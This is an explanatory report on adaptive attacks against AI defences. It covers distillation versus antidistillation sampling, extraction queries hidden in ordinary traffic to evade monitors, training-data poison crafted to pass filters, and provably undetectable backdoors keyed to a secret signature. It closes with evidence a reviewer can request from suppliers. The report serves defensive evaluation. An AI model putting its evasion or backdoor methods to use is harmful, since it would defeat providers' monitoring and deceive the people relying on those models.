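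Neither budget counts work on the attacker's own computers, because the provider can't limit it. The budgets are separate because repeating a question takes one more query, while writing a good new question may take an expert's time.

Libon and colleagues used this framework to re-test antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher towards words that make poor training material. They kept the original models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, and focused on five strength settings where the teacher still answered at least 70% of problems correctly. In the table, "undefended" means a student whose teacher is equally inaccurate, but because of ordinary randomness.

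| Attacker | Query budget | Interface | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they arrive | 5,231 | Text only | Falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20% |
| Cleans up the answers first | 5,231 | Text only | Better than with no distillation at all five settings |
| Cleans up the answers and asks some questions again | 10,462 or more | Text only | Almost the undefended level at the three weakest settings |
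| Does the same and can also start the teacher's answers | Up to 20,924 | Text and prefill | Almost the undefended level at all five settings |

The second attacker has the same budget and access as the first. In the original test, the defence's stronger settings made the student perform worse than if it had not been trained on the teacher's answers, but a simple clean-up of the data reversed this. The original result therefore depended on the attacker not cleaning the data.

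Prefill, an API feature that lets a customer write the opening of the model's answer, raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. A product team could unknowingly weaken a defence by adding a feature like this for honest customers, so the provider should repeat its tests whenever the API changes.

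Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a realistic query budget for the attacker. Because the defence makes the teacher less accurate, honest customers have to repeat some questions, and an attacker will be willing to do at least as much. A stronger defence therefore means that a fair test must allow the attacker more queries. If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, answering all 5,231 questions correctly would take about 7,500 queries on average, but the true number is higher because some questions are much harder than others. At the stronger settings, this "matched-utility" budget brought the student almost back to the undefended level.

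The re-test covered one defence, small models and one kind of problem. Asking again helps most when the attacker can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for mathematics problems with published solutions and much harder for legal advice. The additional queries cost money and give the provider's query detector more evidence, so antidistillation sampling might be more useful alongside monitoring than it was in this test. But the researchers weren't looking for the strongest possible attack, so a determined distiller might do better than they did.

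### Distillation as a game

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the contest as a game between the teacher's owner and the student's developer. The owner moves first by altering the teacher's answers, but can't change them so much that customers would stop using the service. The developer sees the altered answers and decides how much weight to give each one in training. If v is how much an answer helps the student, the owner is looking for:

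the minimum, over allowed alterations, of (the maximum, over allowed weightings, of the average v)

One budget limits how far the altered teacher can depart from the original, and another limits how selectively the student's developer can use the teacher's answers. Earlier tests in effect set the second budget to zero, so the student was what Allouah and colleagues call passive, learning equally from every answer. Their adaptive student gives more weight to the answers that help it most, but sends no new queries and rewrites nothing. A real attacker could do all three, so the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what a defence leaks.

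The same mathematics gives the owner a rule, which is to make an answer less likely the more it would help a student. Antidistillation sampling roughly follows this rule, but estimating how much each word helps is slow. Allouah and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE). It assumes that the most helpful words are those the teacher considers much more likely than a small proxy student does. It chooses each token with a probability proportional to:

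(teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

The provider sets γ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%. If γ is 0.5, the two tokens become equally likely.

The table shows the results on school mathematics.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
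|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appeared to lower a passive student's score by 23 points, but it lowered the score of an adaptive student, which chose its training material carefully, by only 5. On a harder set of problems, the passive student scored 9% and the adaptive student 13% under either defence, compared with about 15% without a defence.

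The adaptive test also changes which defence looks better. Antidistillation sampling did better against the passive student, so a provider who saw only those results might choose it. The adaptive student scored slightly lower under PoE, but the gap is too small to be sure of after three runs. PoE is also much faster, and a judge model rated its reasoning easier to check, so a provider would have good reasons to prefer it.

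In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues found that even passive students learned something useful from the reasoning summaries that commercial models provide. Summarising therefore also needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts.

### Extraction queries hidden in ordinary traffic

An attacker can also adapt to a query detector by making a campaign look more like ordinary use. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measures how much the attacker loses by doing this. The researchers built campaigns in which half the queries were real users' questions, then trained student models on the answers each campaign would have collected.

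How much the attacker lost by mixing in ordinary questions depended on the student model. A model with 360 million parameters scored 3.5% on school mathematics before distillation. It gained 7.5 points from 1,000 mathematics queries and 15.9 points from 10,000. When half the queries were ordinary questions, it gained 3 to 4 points less at every campaign size, because those questions taught it no mathematics. A mixed campaign of 10,000 queries raised its score about as much as 5,000 mathematics queries alone.

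A more capable student, with 500 million parameters, stopped improving within 100 queries, so wasting half its queries made no measurable difference. The researchers distinguish between extraction, where the student gains an ability it lacked, and elicitation, where a few examples bring out an ability it already had. A detector increases the number of queries that extraction takes but has little effect on elicitation. A provider that tests its detector with a student that already has the ability could wrongly conclude that attackers lose nothing by evading it, or that the few queries it blocked had prevented a large loss.

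### Poison written to pass a filter

Someone poisoning training data has an advantage over a distiller, because they can test documents against their own copy of a published filter without anyone noticing. Nasr and colleagues list work by Qi and colleagues (2023) among the adaptive attacks that broke backdoor defences. Qi's team designed poison to resemble clean data in the features that filters inspect. This undermines methods such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, which depend on poisoned examples differing from clean ones.

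A filter's detection rate on language-model data can also fall sharply when the poison changes, as it did in the Phantom Transfer experiments. If the rate falls from 99% to 6%, an attacker who needs to get 250 poisoned documents past the filter has to plant only 266 instead of 25,000.

Changing a poisoned document to get past a filter may weaken its effect on the model. In a fair test, the developer therefore gives a red team the filter, its threshold and a limit on the number of documents, then trains a model on the documents that get through and checks whether the poison affected it. The defence also succeeds if poison passes the filter but has no effect.

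### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some researchers have asked whether better tests could ever solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate in every test the bank runs, but the company has a secret key that lets it change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

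The first of the two constructions uses digital signatures. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. Someone who can query the model but can't inspect it has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof relies on the assumption that nobody can forge digital signatures, as does much of internet security.

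The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the model's parameters and training data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

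The proof for the second construction does not cover the training of large language models. In both constructions, the attacker is the one who trains the model, not an outsider who posts poisoned web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures, but that now looks optimistic because such methods are poorly suited to web text.

It may be possible to prevent or disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, though producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. A little extra training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that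 signature-based backdoors can survive it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, any examples sufficient to teach the model which inputs are triggers are also sufficient to teach a defender's model the same rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples wouldn't help the attacker, because the poisoned model wouldn't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

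This result applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs the model's parameters and a good sample of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a buyer who has just downloaded a model has no such sample. The result is more useful after an incident, when logs may contain many triggering inputs and the defender wants to block every input that fits the rule instead of one input at a time. It doesn't cover attackers who craft the training inputs themselves around a secret key.

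### Limits on watching queries

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether a provider can guarantee protection against extraction by analysing queries alone. An ideal detector would let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone trying to copy it. Karchmer proves that no efficient detector can do both for models that a reasonably small decision tree (a series of simple questions about the input) could reproduce. Any such detector fails because an attacker can choose queries that get past it and still reveal information about the model.

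The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. In this problem, someone has to work out which bits in a string determine an answer when some of the example answers are wrong. Cryptographers generally believe it is hard, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to large language models, which are far more complex than small decision trees. It also doesn't show that a covert attack would be cheap enough for a real distiller. Because it covers only detectors that analyse queries, it is a reason to investigate accounts in addition to monitoring queries.

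### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its attack taxonomy. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a finite set of rules and concludes that some harmful prompt will always get past them. NIST used the proof to argue for continuous monitoring and updating.

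The mathematics in the 2025 manuscript supports a narrower conclusion, that the guardrails can't prove that every program able to print a particular harmful prompt is longer than a certain length. Whether the prompt is harmful is a separate question. A filter that rejected every prompt would let nothing harmful through, even though it couldn't prove the statement about length either. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that every useful filter has a gap. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for that.

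The proof also concerns prompts that an organisation's policy forbids, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. But a distiller can collect training data through individually acceptable questions, and someone who poisons training data may never send a prompt. The proof also doesn't show how hard it would be to find the next successful attack.

NIST's practical advice is still sound. It recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers update their guardrails against what the red teams find, and that organisations plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A provider worried about extraction could do the same by running test extraction campaigns on a schedule, adjusting its detector after each one, and deciding in advance who will act when it discovers a real campaign.

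### Raising the attacker's costs

A partial defence can still be useful despite these limits. Vassilev's aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have, and a defence can contribute to that without stopping every attack. In the small experiments above, attackers needed roughly twice as many queries for the same gain when they hid them among ordinary questions, and about twice as many to largely overcome antidistillation sampling at its weaker settings. If both effects held at a larger scale and multiplied, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would need 64 million. The distiller would have to buy four times as many accounts or send four times as much traffic through each one, and either would give the provider more chances to notice.

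The provider also has to consider how much a defence degrades its own service. On school mathematics, antidistillation sampling made answers take nearly three times as long and lowered both the teacher's accuracy and an adaptive student's accuracy by five points. That is worthwhile only if the provider limits the defence to accounts it has strong reasons to suspect.

The argument from cost is weaker for poisoning, because publishing another thousand web pages may cost very little and an attacker can leave them online until a developer collects them. Defenders against poisoning therefore rely more on limiting what a compromised model can do.

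### What to ask a supplier for

A reviewer can ask for five pieces of evidence. The answers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker assumed | "Up to 50,000 queries from 500 accounts, 10,000 different questions, text answers only, and full knowledge of our method" | "Sophisticated attackers" |
| False alarm rate at the working threshold | "0.1% of accounts a month, measured on 30,000 honest accounts at the threshold we use" | "An AUC of 0.98" |
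| Results against an informed attacker | "An outside team completed four of ten test campaigns, and its best student gained six points" | "No successful attacks on a standard benchmark" |
| Date of the last test | "October 2026, on the current model and API" | "Tested before launch" |
| Plan for updates | "New test campaigns every three months, and a retest after any change to the model or API" | "We improve our systems continuously" |

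The third answer is more credible because it includes failures. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that the defence should withstand testers' best efforts to break it. A supplier that reports no failures should therefore explain who attacked the defence, how long they had, and what they knew about it. If the designers did all the testing, the reviewer should ask for an outside test.

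For a poisoning filter, the supplier should state how many documents the assumed attacker can plant, what behaviour they want to cause, and whether they have a copy of the filter. The supplier should also report whether the attack worked in a model trained on the filtered data.

Some suppliers will refuse to share these details because attackers could use them. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a detector's exact threshold, but it doesn't justify withholding the results from an independent assessor or a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the defence would fail once someone learned how it works, the reviewer should assume that an attacker will eventually find out.
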